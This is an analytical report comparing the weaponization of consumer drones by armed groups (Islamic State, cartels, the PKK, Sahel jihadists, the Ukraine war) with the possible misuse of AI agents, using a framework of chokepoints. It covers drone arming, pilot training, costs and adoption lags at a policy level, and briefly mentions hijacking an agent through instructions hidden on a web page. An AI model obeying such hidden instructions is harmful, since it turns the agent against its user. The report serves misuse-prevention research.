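# What the weaponization of consumer drones predicts about the misuse of general-purpose AI agents

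## What is being compared, and what makes a chokepoint hold?

A consumer drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that anyone can buy, either ready to fly or as hobby parts. Most owners use theirs for filming, surveying or racing. From about 2014, non-state armed groups turned them into weapons. The best-known early case is the Islamic State's programme in Iraq and Syria. Drug cartels and national armies followed. Manufacturers and governments tried to prevent this with software restrictions, halts to sales and export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad.

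A general-purpose AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so it can carry out many kinds of multi-step tasks with little supervision. Companies use agents to write software and process paperwork, and some criminals and state hackers use them to break into computer systems. Drones and agents are both dual-use, meaning they have civilian uses as well as harmful or military ones, and their suppliers want to serve ordinary customers but not dangerous ones.

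A chokepoint is a step or supply that a misuser needs and that someone else can deny, watch or withdraw. People have tried chokepoints on consumer drones for more than a decade and on AI agents for only a few years, so the drone record may offer some early evidence about which kinds hold. To interpret that record, we need to know the parts of each product, because every control acts on a particular part.

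### The parts of a drone

The typical consumer drone is a quadcopter, a light airframe with four propellers driven by electric motors and a rechargeable battery. It tilts and turns by spinning some motors faster than others. A small onboard computer, the flight controller, calculates those speeds. According to teaching slides from George Mason University, it takes in signals from the radio receiver, GPS module, battery monitor and motion sensors, and regulates the motors through small circuits called electronic speed controllers. The pilot only has to indicate where the drone should go. One radio link carries those commands to the drone, and another carries the camera's picture back. The US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, named much the same parts as critical components when it acted against foreign-made drones in December 2025.

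Consumer drones have improved quickly. In the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, Dulligan, Freeman and colleagues (2025) compared the specifications of 22 models sold between 2013 and 2024 by DJI, a Chinese company with more than 70% of the market. DJI's first Phantom, from 2013, had a radio range of 0.62 miles, while two models from 2023 reached 12.43 miles. These are DJI's own figures from sites with little interference, and the ranges would be shorter in a city. Many of the 22 models cost less than $1,000. Battery life is still the obvious limit, and most drones can fly for only around 20 to 40 minutes, according to Which?'s *How to buy the best drone*.

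A ready-to-fly model comes from one manufacturer as a finished product. T3's *DJI Mavic 2 Pro vs DJI FPV* lists the aircraft, a remote controller, a battery and charger, spare propellers and some phone cables in the Mavic's box. The manufacturer also writes the software, so it can build in functions the buyer never asked for. The drone website Greverse mentions automatic return to the take-off point, altitude limits and geofencing, which keeps a drone out of listed areas.

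FPV (first-person-view) drones grew out of racing, and the pilot steers them through a live camera feed, usually in goggles. The retailer GetFPV's *A Beginner’s Guide to FPV* sorts the parts into a flight system, a power system and a video system, which the builder mounts on a frame. Each part can come from a different maker. The builder also chooses the flight controller's software, and the Ukrainian retailer FPVUA gives Betaflight and iNav as examples. A beginner in AIN.UA's *Stories of Ukrainians who assemble kamikaze drones* (2024) said his first drone cost about 17,000 hryvnia (roughly $450), plus 4,000 hryvnia for tools. The Economist's *How racing drones are used as improvised missiles in Ukraine* describes both sides using consumer quadcopters to track the enemy and drop grenades, and racing drones as one-way weapons. FPV drones are harder to fly, but they are light, fast and cheap.

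Who supplied a drone matters more for restricting its use than whether the pilot flies it with goggles. DJI and others also sell FPV drones as finished products, with what the camera retailer MPB calls safety mechanisms and comfort functions. When an owner assembles a drone from parts, no single company has supplied the whole machine, and nobody can add a restriction to it afterwards.

### The parts of an AI agent

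An agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. The agent makes a plan, takes a step, checks what happened and revises the plan. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent filing expenses from a business trip. The agent reads each photographed receipt, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and files the claim. If the expenses system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent may ask the user whether to look up the company's policy before trying again.

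Definitions of an AI agent vary. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, stress planning, adaptation and action on the outside world "with little to no human oversight". Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed criteria they could check for each product. To enter their index, an agent had to choose its own tools, manage at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, and be able to change things on a computer rather than only converse. It also had to be general-purpose in practice, which ruled out products that only write code or only analyse legal documents.

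Anthropic counts four components of an AI agent: the model, the tools, the environment it runs in, and the harness. The harness is the surrounding software, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails that turn a model into a working agent. Two other things matter for cutting off a misuser: computing power, since a large model needs specialised chips to run at a useful speed, and the account through which a user reaches the model or rents the chips.

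What an agent can do depends partly on its harness. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka attributes much of the recent practical progress to how people use models, alongside better models. But a harness is probably easier to get than a leading model. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 products in their index have an open-source framework or harness, while nearly all 30 depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The index covers widely used commercial products up to the end of 2025, so it is weak evidence about what misusers choose.

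The most important difference among agents is how the user gets the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and the user never holds a copy. The provider can screen requests, refuse some of them, close a user's account and apply a fix for every user at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, which are the trained parameters that determine the model's responses.

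The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access to AI models. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next come access through an app, access through code, and access that lets customers retrain the model for their own needs. Then come downloadable weights, and finally full release of weights, data and code. The developer loses the most control once the weights can be downloaded, because it cannot recall the copies, users can remove safeguards much more easily, and the model can run where nobody monitors it. Sites that distribute models can still take one down, which the report calls a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though a motivated one can find a copy elsewhere. Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented machines still has an account, but with a cloud company instead of the developer.

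Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. A hosted model and a ready-to-fly drone both stay tied to a company after the customer has paid, but downloaded weights and a home-built FPV drone do not.

### What counts as misuse

Misuse here means deliberate harm by a person or group that uses the technology. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, distinguish two kinds of agent misuse, and the comparison covers both. A malicious actor can deploy their own agent or hijack someone else's, for instance by hiding instructions on a web page that the agent will read. The comparison excludes what researchers call misalignment, in which an agent acts against its operator's wishes although nobody intended harm.

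Armies fit the definition of misuse awkwardly, because a Ukrainian unit that arms a camera drone to defend its country is not committing a crime. Military purchases still belong in the evidence because they ran into the same controls. Dulligan and colleagues note that DJI suspended operations in both Russia and Ukraine over battlefield use of its products. However, armies have far more money and staff than most armed groups, so a control that failed against an army might have worked against a smaller buyer.

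### Five tests of a chokepoint

The five tests below are a working framework, not an established standard, and they overlap with an earlier list. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that AI chips make a good point of control for four reasons: large-scale use is detectable, sellers can withhold chips because they are physical goods, computing power is easy to measure, and a few companies dominate key steps of the supply chain. That list suits a government that wants to monitor and steer large AI projects. Misusers are often small and look for ways around controls, so the tests here also cover whether they need the controlled item at all and how soon they could replace it.

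1. The misuser cannot do without it. The only bridge to an island is a good place to check cars. A checkpoint on one of three parallel roads catches mainly the drivers who have not heard about it. A substitute can be somewhat worse and still ruin a chokepoint, provided it does the job.

2. Few suppliers control it. Only a government issues its passports, whereas any supermarket sells kitchen knives. Market share can mislead. If the biggest shop in town refuses to sell someone a knife, that person walks to the next shop, so the number that counts is how many suppliers would serve the misuser, the careless ones included.

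3. Someone can tell harmful use from ordinary use. A pharmacist who receives prescriptions for the same opioid from five different doctors has grounds to refuse the patient. A hardware shop that sells a length of rope has nothing to go on. Suppliers in the shop's position can serve everyone or refuse everyone, and refusing everyone puts the cost on honest customers.

4. Someone can withdraw access after the sale. A hotel can cancel a lost key card from the front desk, but a lost metal key works until somebody changes the lock. Goods that run out are a partial exception. Nobody can recall an ink cartridge, yet a customer who cannot buy the next one soon stops printing.

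5. Replacement time is long. Replacement time is how long a misuser needs to restore access after a control has cut it off. A person who loses an email account can open another in minutes. A shop that loses its card-payment service may wait weeks while another bank vets it.

Research on online crime offers some support for the fifth test. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) summarises a series of measurement studies that found the same imbalance. Accounts, web traffic and servers are cheap and easy to multiply, while channels for collecting money are scarce, subject to identity checks and slow to expand. In the spam trade, a handful of banks cleared the vast majority of purchases, and those banks were much harder to replace than web domains. These studies concern crime for profit, and the finding about banks may not apply to an armed group that wants to destroy a vehicle, because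 the group does not need to collect a payment from the victim. The question of which resource is slowest to replace still applies.

Adding the five answers up into a score would be a mistake. A control that fails the first test is nearly useless however well it does on the others, because the misuser can do without the thing being controlled. A control that fails the third can still work if a society is willing to give up the ordinary use as well. The second and fifth answers tend to be related, because a misuser with twenty possible suppliers can usually find a new one quickly. The answers also depend on who wants access, since an organised gang may need only an afternoon to replace a bank account that would take a teenager months.

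### Denial, delay and added cost

Whether a leaky chokepoint has failed depends on its purpose. A control can aim to deny misusers a capability entirely or to delay their getting it. It can also aim to make misuse more expensive, require more skill, raise the risk of arrest or cause more attempts to fail, so that fewer people try and fewer of them succeed.

No bicycle lock can stop a thief who has power tools and plenty of time, so every lock fails if the standard is denial. A lock can still delay the thief long enough if cutting through it takes five minutes and a neighbour comes out after three. The extra effort of cutting it may also lead the thief to take the next bicycle instead, which protects one owner but harms another.

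Criminologists call that last outcome displacement. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) reviews crime prevention that works by raising the effort and risk of an offence and lowering its rewards. The main criticisms of this approach are displacement, in which the crime moves to another place, time, method or target, and adaptation, in which offenders learn about the measure and find a way past it. Both are reasons to measure total harm as well as what happens at the point of control, because a ban can stop suspicious orders at one shop without reducing the number of attacks.

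The value of delay depends on what defenders do with the time. For AI, this time is the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, in which people can build defences. A year's delay is a real gain if software companies use it to repair their products, but if they repair nothing, it only postpones the same attacks by a year.

How much a chokepoint must achieve depends on the harm. A bank that stops nine frauds in ten is doing well, and making fraud more expensive to commit may be enough. But if nine attempts to release a pathogen are stopped, the tenth could still start an epidemic, so success would require denial, or a delay long enough to prepare vaccines and hospitals.

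## How much skill did it take to arm a hobby drone?

The Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that declared a caliphate in parts of Iraq and Syria in June 2014, was the first group to arm consumer drones on a large scale. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) traces the programme's history using US court exhibits, captured paperwork, press reports and interviews. It describes a complex organisation using simple drones, so a single answer to how much skill the group needed would be misleading.

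### From shopping lists to a bombing campaign

Between October 2014 and August 2015, a buyer for the group ordered drone parts and other equipment from at least nine companies in the United States and Canada. Rassler, citing an FBI agent, reports that the group probably wanted the equipment for a project to counter the American and allied drones that were watching and attacking it, rather than for the bombing campaign.

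Better evidence of a plan to arm drones comes from 21 documents that the researcher Vera Mironova obtained in Mosul, an Iraqi city the group had captured. *The Islamic State's Drone Documents* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2017) concludes that they all appear to date from 2015. They include a standard four-page form that operators completed after a flight. It had equipment checklists, a place to record whether the mission had succeeded, and a list of six mission types, two of which were attacks. Only two completed forms were found, from different provinces, and both were for training flights. The sample is tiny, but it suggests the group was planning for armed drones about a year before it killed anyone with one.

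In October 2016 Kurdish forces brought down one of the group's drones and took it back to their base, where a bomb hidden inside killed two soldiers. The trick relied on surprise, so it could not work for long. In January 2017 the group released a video showing nearly a dozen examples of quadcopters dropping small munitions on vehicles and people. The video was propaganda, and its editors had every reason to cut the misses, but by that spring the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, described a 24-hour period in early 2017 when 70 drones flew, with 12 overhead at one point. *On the Horizon* (Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, 2025) instead places the peak of the bombings in spring 2016, which looks like an error because that is before both the Kurdish deaths and the video.

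Military officials believed that the drone bombs had killed more than a dozen people in total, a low toll for so many attacks. Injuries were far more common. A surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital was receiving at least ten drone casualties a day.

### Four kinds of skill

Arming drones takes at least four kinds of skill: modifying the aircraft, flying it, obtaining explosives, and running supply, training and production at scale.

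Modifying the aircraft was the easy part. The Islamic State took ordinary quadcopters and added a small device that released a munition. Rassler repeats a judgement that a "sophisticated high schooler" could have put the device together. The phrase came from Timothy Reuter, a drone-industry representative whom the Combating Terrorism Center interviewed in 2017, and he seems to have been talking more generally about the equipment on the group's shopping lists. His judgement is also one person's untested opinion. The speed of imitation is stronger evidence, since Iraqi forces were bombing the group with their own converted drones by April 2017, about three months after the video.

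Basic flying of a camera drone was easy too. Hambling (2025), in *Moving Targets*, notes that even DJI's first Phantom could hover in place in wind, because the autopilot did most of the flying. Euromaidan Press (2024) says a person can fly DJI's Mavic, a small folding camera drone, after minimal training. Learning to use one well in a war takes longer. The Islamic State ran pilot schools, and according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*, one Ukrainian army centre spends 39 days qualifying a soldier on a Mavic. That course includes classroom teaching and has to meet an army's standards, so it probably provides much more training than an attacker would need.

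Explosives were in principle a much bigger obstacle, but the Islamic State had already overcome that. It had seized cities, factories and military stores, and was making its own rockets and mortars. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, inspected workshops in Mosul in 2016 and described a centrally controlled industrial system with quality inspectors and regular production reports. When the drone teams ran low on one kind of munition, they used another.

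Arming a drone is much harder for someone without an arsenal. Hambling considers munitions the hardest part of most attacks, because skilled bomb makers are far rarer than drone users. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage likewise call arming the drone a "key hurdle" for individuals, and a point at which investigators may notice them. This fits with the high-schooler remark if the difficulty lies mainly in the explosive and not in the device that drops it. But in 2019 an American named Jason Muzzicato attacked a former girlfriend's home with a DJI drone and homemade bombs. Hambling is surprised that such attacks have not been more common, and he points out that some drone attacks would need no explosives.

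Running a drone campaign took the most skill. ISIL's drone unit belonged to a brigade under the group's Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development, which also oversaw weapons production. The National's *ISIL develops its drone tactics in the skies over Mosul* reports the discovery of about half a dozen sites in Mosul where the group had stored and modified drones. Operators there had instructions to write daily mission reports and monthly reports on the difficulties they faced. The group also recruited technical specialists, asked sympathetic engineers for advice online, and bought drones and parts through intermediaries in several countries.

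Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage think most other groups would struggle to repeat this. They doubt a group could sustain a large drone campaign without territory or some other haven, resilient suppliers, or help from a state. They think such a group would more likely stockpile drones for one attack or a short series.

The end of the campaign supports their view. In the summer of 2017 US aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders whom the military held responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing the drones. The group was losing Mosul in the same months. Reported sightings of its drones fell to seven in September. The effects of the air strikes and the lost territory are hard to separate, but neither made the release device harder to build. The group lost the places and people that had allowed it to use the device a hundred times a month.

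### What FPV drones changed

The racing drones that became common in Ukraine after 2022 shifted more of the difficulty to flying. Hambling traces their use as weapons to soldiers who had flown them for fun before the war, so the early users already had years of practice.

Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, spent six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian FPV team. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, he explains why the drones are hard to fly. He writes that hobbyists wanted agile machines and accepted that they would be unstable. An FPV drone cannot really hover or linger over a target. The drones his team used were built without a compass or satellite navigation to save money, so the pilot relied on knowledge of the terrain and directions from a navigator. Even experienced pilots often hit trees and power lines.

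Published training times run from six days to about five months, largely because they describe different stages of learning:

- **Basic flying.** The Irish Times' *Ukrainians and foreigners train for drone warfare at Kyiv's Killhouse Academy* (2025) describes a course of at least six days, open to civilians, for 8,000 hryvnia (€165). It covers only the fundamentals.
- **Early wartime courses.** DroneXL (2023), summarising a France 24 report, mentions an intensive two-week programme for soldiers. Defense One (2023) says only that pilots needed "weeks of training" before they were ready for the front.
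- **Standard military courses.** Jajcay puts the basic course at about five weeks and doubts the quality of its graduates. By spring 2026 the army centre in Kyiv Post's article was taking close to two months to train an FPV pilot.
- **Working alone.** A commander in one brigade told Kyiv Post that new pilots then fly under supervision for about three months before the average one can handle most missions solo.

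These courses are long for a weapon with a reputation for being simple, but they start with people who have never flown a drone, and the army centre's instructors say that few fail. Most of the pilots Jajcay met had skipped the formal course and learned on the job. So the skill seems to depend more on time, practice and someone to learn from than on unusual talent.

How much the pilot matters is less certain. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) reports that interviewees in Ukraine repeatedly said up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot. This figure is an estimate rather than a measurement, and many of the interviewees trained pilots or sold drones with training included. The interviews suggest that practitioners see the pilot as the main constraint, but they don't establish the exact percentage.

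Someone also has to build the FPV drones. Hambling says that a person can assemble a basic one from commercial parts in a few hours, and that a Ukrainian project called Victory Drones teaches civilian volunteers to do it. One volunteer might make ten a month, which are then checked for quality. Making them reliable is harder. About a quarter of the drones that reached Jajcay's team couldn't take off because of a fault, which he blames on cheap parts and the variety of workshops. Somebody with only two or three drones has less room for failure than an army, which can strip the faulty ones for spares.

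FPV drones take this extra effort, but they are much cheaper than a new Mavic, which Hambling prices at just under $2,500. DroneXL put the price of an FPV drone at roughly $600 in 2023. *Embracing Drone Diversity* (Kunertova, 2025) puts it below $500, compared with thousands of dollars for a military-grade loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Just Security gives $300 to $400 for the drones Ukraine was mass-producing by 2026. These figures may not all cover the same equipment.

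However, an FPV drone can make only one successful attack, while a camera drone can return and drop another munition. Jajcay estimates that materials cost about $500 for one FPV sortie and less than $100 for one drop from a reusable drone. His team hit its target on 43% of sorties, so each hit took nearly $1,200 in materials. The success rate falls to between 20% and 30% when the missions the team had to decline are included.

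The main gain from an FPV drone is precision, because the pilot can steer it all the way to impact. It can hit a moving vehicle or fly in through an opening, which is very difficult with a dropped grenade. Hambling calls FPV drones the main anti-tank weapon of the war. Jajcay is much less impressed, because most of his team's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit, and only a single-digit percentage achieved something that no other weapon could have.

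Both accounts can be true, since Hambling describes an entire war and Jajcay describes one team in a heavily contested sector. Enemy jamming alone brought down the drone in 31% of that team's sorties. An armed group attacking people without jammers would not face that problem, so Jajcay's hit rate may understate what such a group could do.

### How the know-how spread

Much of the knowledge was public before anyone used it in a war. According to Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, racing pilots had shared footage and techniques for years on sites like YouTube, and both the Russian and Ukrainian armies drew on hobbyists' forums and video tutorials. Almost all of this material had an innocent purpose. Removing it would have meant shutting down a hobby, which few people would have seen a reason to do at the time.

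Other instructions had a violent purpose from the start. *The Islamic State's Emerging Drone Instruction Ecosystem* (Sangwan, 2026) describes how the group's supporters moved technical teaching online after the group lost the territory where it had trained people in person. One supporter began publishing drone manuals in April 2024. They were fairly easy to find at first, but since October 2024 readers have had to ask the publisher for them personally. Sangwan judges from the manuals' content that they could enable someone with a limited technical background to build a working armed drone, but she gives no example of a reader who did. Written instructions also cannot replace the weeks of practice that Ukrainian pilots need, though simulators and hobby flying can provide some of that practice.

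People who learn these skills can also take them elsewhere. Matlack and Gill report that three Ukrainian charities have trained more than 250,000 people in drone-related skills since 2022, and the Irish Times notes that foreigners can attend the Killhouse courses. Some foreigners who served with drone teams have gone home, and Jajcay went on to a doctorate in Prague. There is little public evidence of returning fighters passing their skills to armed groups, though it is plausible that some will. The clearest reported transfer was deliberate. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage cite reports that in late 2024 Ukrainian intelligence sent about 20 experienced operators and 150 FPV drones to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the rebel group that went on to take Damascus.

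### Can anyone do it?

Hambling writes that "any actor can acquire and fly drones, carry out precision strikes" from a distance and get past older defences. This holds up well for acquiring and flying camera drones, but the ability to carry out precision strikes depends on the actor.

Almost anyone can buy a hobby drone and learn to fly it, but arming one is harder, and sustaining a campaign of attacks is harder still. An armed group that already has explosives needs very little else for a few crude attacks, and perhaps one or two months of training for first-person-view (FPV) attacks. A lone individual usually has no munition and risks arrest while trying to make one. Neither can carry out dozens of attacks every month without replacing drones and training pilots faster than they lose them.

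Piloting skill is the requirement most likely to shrink. Hambling reports that a growing number of FPV drones can, for a few hundred dollars extra, lock on to a target and finish the approach after the radio link fails. He expects greater autonomy to let one person launch several drones without skilled pilots. That would save an attacker weeks of training, but the attacker would still need to obtain explosives.

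## How fast did armed consumer drones spread, and to whom?

The Islamic State's bombing campaign had faded by late 2017, but other groups had seen that a cheap quadcopter could drop bombs. Over the next nine years, insurgents, cartels and armies in Latin America, Asia, Africa and Europe armed consumer drones. Some went from a first attack to regular use in under a year, while others took several years.

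These lags are approximate. Armed groups rarely announce a first attempt, so the first known attack may come well after the actual first. "Regular use" is also a judgement, and here means that attacks had become frequent enough to be an ordinary part of the conflict.

### From first attack to regular use

The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting the Turkish state, was among the first groups to use armed consumer drones after the Islamic State did. *Off the Shelf* (Chávez and Swed, 2020) dates the PKK's first armed drone attack to August 2017, when an off-the-shelf drone carrying an explosive wounded two Turkish soldiers. The group attempted a dozen more attacks in two weeks of March 2019.

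Mexican cartels started just as early but progressed more slowly. They had used drones for smuggling since the early 2010s (GNET, *From Kyiv to Culiacán*, 2026) and had dropped explosives from them since at least 2017 (Armament Research Services, *Mexican Drug Cartel Use of UAV-delivered Munitions*). For several years outsiders had only fragmentary reports. In April 2021 Mexico's defence secretary confirmed attacks in at least three states, including one that wounded two police officers (Texas Public Radio, 2026). That autumn a cartel released a video of itself bombing a building, which War on the Rocks treats as confirmation of the earlier reports.

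In Myanmar, resistance forces began using armed drones after the military seized power in 2021. In *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, Haugstvedt (2024) recorded 27 attacks there by the end of 2023, nearly one a month, counting only incidents he could verify. The People's Defence Force carried out most of them against the army.

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russian-backed separatists in Ukraine used drones to blow up an arms depot, causing an estimated $1 billion in damage, according to Chávez and Swed. But armed drones became central to the fighting only after the invasion. By December 2022, the Washington Post was calling the conflict the first full-scale drone war, a description that covers military drones as well as consumer ones.

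Armed consumer drones came later to the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri, 2026) analysed 245 drone incidents in seven West and Central African countries between September 2023 and early July 2026. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, carried out the first, bombing a militia camp in central Mali. Its drone use spread to Burkina Faso in January 2024 and Togo in April 2025, and by June 2025 it was running sustained drone operations across several borders.

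| Who | First known armed use | Regular use by | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Islamic State | October 2016 | Spring 2017 | About 6 months |
| PKK | August 2017 | March 2019 | 19 months |
| Mexican cartels | 2017 | Between 2021 and 2023 | 4 to 6 years |
| Myanmar's resistance | 2021 or later | End of 2023 | Under 3 years |
| Ukraine and Russia | February 2022 (start of the full-scale war) | December 2022 | At most 10 months |
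| JNIM | September 2023 | June 2025 | 21 months |

The lags don't get steadily shorter over time. The Islamic State was faster in 2017 than JNIM was in 2025. The two shortest lags belong to organisations fighting large conventional battles, whose commanders urgently needed cheap air power and could try it out every day. The cartels fought on and off and had other ways to kill people. These differences may explain the lags, but six cases are too few to establish that.

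In the Sahel, the lag between one group's adoption of drones and the next group's shrank. Tuareg rebels in northern Mali, now called the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), carried out their first drone attack ten months after JNIM's. The Islamic State's West African branch followed in December 2024, and its Sahel branch in January 2026. Lyammouri puts the shortest delay between one group's adoption of a capability and another's at two months. Late adopters could also start with more complex operations. The Sahel branch first used drones in a combined drone and ground assault on Niger's main military airfield, although sources disagree about whether the drones attacked anything or were used only for surveillance.

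All these lags are measured from the first attack, so they leave out preparation time. Lyammouri estimates, using Ukrainian training data adjusted for local conditions, that JNIM needed about three months to prepare its first strike. In March 2026 the FLA sent about 25 drones against a military camp at Gao airport, and by the same method it may have started preparing as early as July 2024. These are model estimates, and nobody observed the training.

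Groups that adopted drones early did not always keep improving. JNIM carries out more drone attacks than any other group in the region, but Lyammouri found no new capability in over a year. The FLA is more skilled, but the footage it released when it helped seize parts of the city of Kidal in April 2026 showed only four drone attacks. Lyammouri thinks a shortage of drones limits these groups more than a lack of ability does. This is plausible, because the Islamic State's campaign also depended on a steady supply of drones.

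### Which groups took up drones?

Most armed groups had not adopted drones by the end of the 2010s. Chávez and Swed counted 40 groups that had used them, on every continent except Antarctica. Only three of those groups, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, had used military-grade drones, and Iran sponsored all three.

In *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, Chávez and Swed (2024) assembled data on 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019 and tested which characteristics predicted that a group would start a drone programme. They describe this as the first quantitative study of the question. Earlier writers had mostly pictured the typical adopter as an Iranian-sponsored jihadist group that held territory in the Middle East.

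Chávez and Swed found that the strongest predictor of adoption was a group's ties to other armed groups. Iranian sponsorship, involvement in the drug trade, and a record of more intensive attacks also made adoption more likely.

One likely reason is that allies who have already armed drones can recommend a model, pass on a supplier's name or lend an instructor, saving a group months of failed experiments. Small Wars Journal's *Terrorist Innovation Model and Drone Adoption Explained* (2026) summarises a compatible argument by the researcher Rueben Dass that terrorist groups rarely invent anything and mostly copy and adapt existing tools.

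Well-connected groups may also be larger, richer or longer-lived, and a statistical association cannot fully separate the effect of their ties from the effect of those advantages. The study covers drone programmes in general, including those for surveillance and propaganda, so it does not show that ties predict armed use equally well. Chávez and Swed's data also end in 2019, before the war in Ukraine gave unconnected groups far more to learn from, so ties might matter less in data from the 2020s.

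### What the market supplied

Armed groups could copy one another's methods, but ordinary drone companies did most of the engineering. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* describes a pattern in which an armed group adopts a new consumer technology early, with poor results. The companies that sell the technology then keep improving it for customers who want to film holidays or survey crops, and the armed group gets a better tool without paying for any research.

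The 22 DJI models compared earlier show the size of this free contribution. Between 2013 and 2024, maximum radio range rose by an average of 0.93 miles a year, flight time by about 1.4 minutes a year and top speed by 1.3 miles per hour a year. The trend in range is fairly consistent, but the trend in speed is weak. Year of release accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in speed, and one FPV model, at 87 miles per hour, is much faster than the rest. The averages also mix small camera drones with farming and cargo models, so they depend partly on which products DJI launched.

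Lifting capacity was rarely an obstacle. DJI publishes payload figures only for its farming and cargo models, but tests by hobbyists and other third parties suggest that 20 of the 22 drones could carry the weight of a small grenade.

Better drones probably made it easier for each later group to start, but they can't explain why armed drones spread at all. The Islamic State ran its campaign with models available by early 2017, when drones had much shorter ranges. Those models were already good enough for a group that wanted to drop small munitions on a nearby checkpoint.

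Armed groups still buy most of the drones they fly. NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, notes in its *Webinar Recap* (2026) that unrelated groups in unrelated conflicts use the same models and tactics. In September 2026 Mexico's security secretary said the drones that troops had seized from criminals were all commercial models (Cuarto Poder, *Drones asegurados son de uso comercial*, 2026). He also rejected tighter rules on buying them.

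### What the war in Ukraine added

Cartels, the PKK and the Islamic State had all attached weapons to consumer drones before 2022, so the spread began before the war in Ukraine. The war added factories, trained people and published experience on a scale no armed group could have paid for.

Lyammouri cites an estimate that Ukraine produced 2.2 million drones in 2024. Many used the same kinds of motors, cameras and flight controllers that hobbyists buy. Orders this large give parts makers a reason to expand and compete on price, and they can sell whatever armies don't buy to anyone else. *On the Horizon* reports that both sides in the war used thousands of DJI drones, and that even state-designed drones, such as Iran's long-range Shahed, contained commercial components. Governments that wanted to cut off armed groups were therefore trying to restrict goods that armies were buying in bulk.

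The war also spread knowledge of how to attack with drones. Soldiers posted footage of attacks, analysts explained why some worked, and GNET describes how this material circulated in online communities far from the front. FPV drones became common in Ukraine after 2022. The Islamic State's West African branch used an FPV-type drone in December 2024, followed by JNIM in February 2025 and the FLA in June 2025, which suggests a delay of roughly two years. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead of a radio link came later and have also spread. Russia fielded them first, Lyammouri dates the FLA's access to July 2025, and Mexico's Jalisco cartel has experimented with them.

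Experienced people carried some of the knowledge with them. El Punto Crítico's *Despliegan grupos criminales mayor tecnología aérea* (2026) summarises a US government assessment, cited by the Washington Post, which describes Mexican cartels recruiting veterans of the war in Ukraine, most of them Colombian. An unnamed American official said that cartels were also sending their own members to Ukraine for experience. GNET says only that cartels may be trying to do this. Anonymous officials who want a tougher policy on cartels have a reason to stress the threat, and the number of people involved is unknown. But training takes weeks or months, so even a few experienced instructors could save a cartel a lot of time.

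*On the Horizon* describes terrorist drone use as long stable periods interrupted by short bursts of change, with experiments until 2014, the Islamic State's breakthrough from 2014 to 2018, and then a plateau until 2024. It forecasts that innovations from Ukraine will set off another burst. Events in the Sahel since then partly support the forecast, since groups there now fly FPV drones and have tried a massed attack. But the war in Ukraine made better methods available to armed groups without giving them an army's supply of drones, and the Sahel groups have not matched the 60 to more than 100 bombings a month that the Islamic State carried out in 2017. Lyammouri's 245 incidents average about seven a month across all groups.

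### How many attacks have there been?

In early December 2026, Mexican media reported about 220 drone incidents involving organised crime between 2021 and 2025. Periódico Zócalo's *Narcodrones* credited a Towson University study, and *Cárteles mexicanos usan drones para lanzar explosivos y transportar drogas* (Zarate, 2026) mentioned attacks in 17 states. The study is almost certainly *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu et al., 2026), which NCITE published in February. Cubukcu works at Towson, and the period and the second-ranked cartel's share of incidents both match.

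Small Wars Journal (2026), in a summary under the same title, gives the exact figure as 221 incidents, 27 of which killed a total of 77 people. The Jalisco cartel accounted for 42 incidents and La Nueva Familia Michoacana for about 28, but in 136 cases the group responsible was unknown. Most attacks were in central Mexico, especially the states of Michoacán and Guerrero, though they have become more dispersed. Use could also be very uneven over time. La Nueva Familia Michoacana carried out 20 attacks in 2024, 15 of them within 72 hours, and only two in 2025.

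Other counts for Mexico vary widely. Haugstvedt counted 22 incidents up to the end of 2023. His later study, which Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026) summarises, has 44 between 2017 and 2024. Armament Research Services gives 260 for 2023 alone, more than NCITE found in five years. Semanario ZETA's *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026) reports more than a thousand between 2020 and 2026, using defence ministry records and independent analyses.

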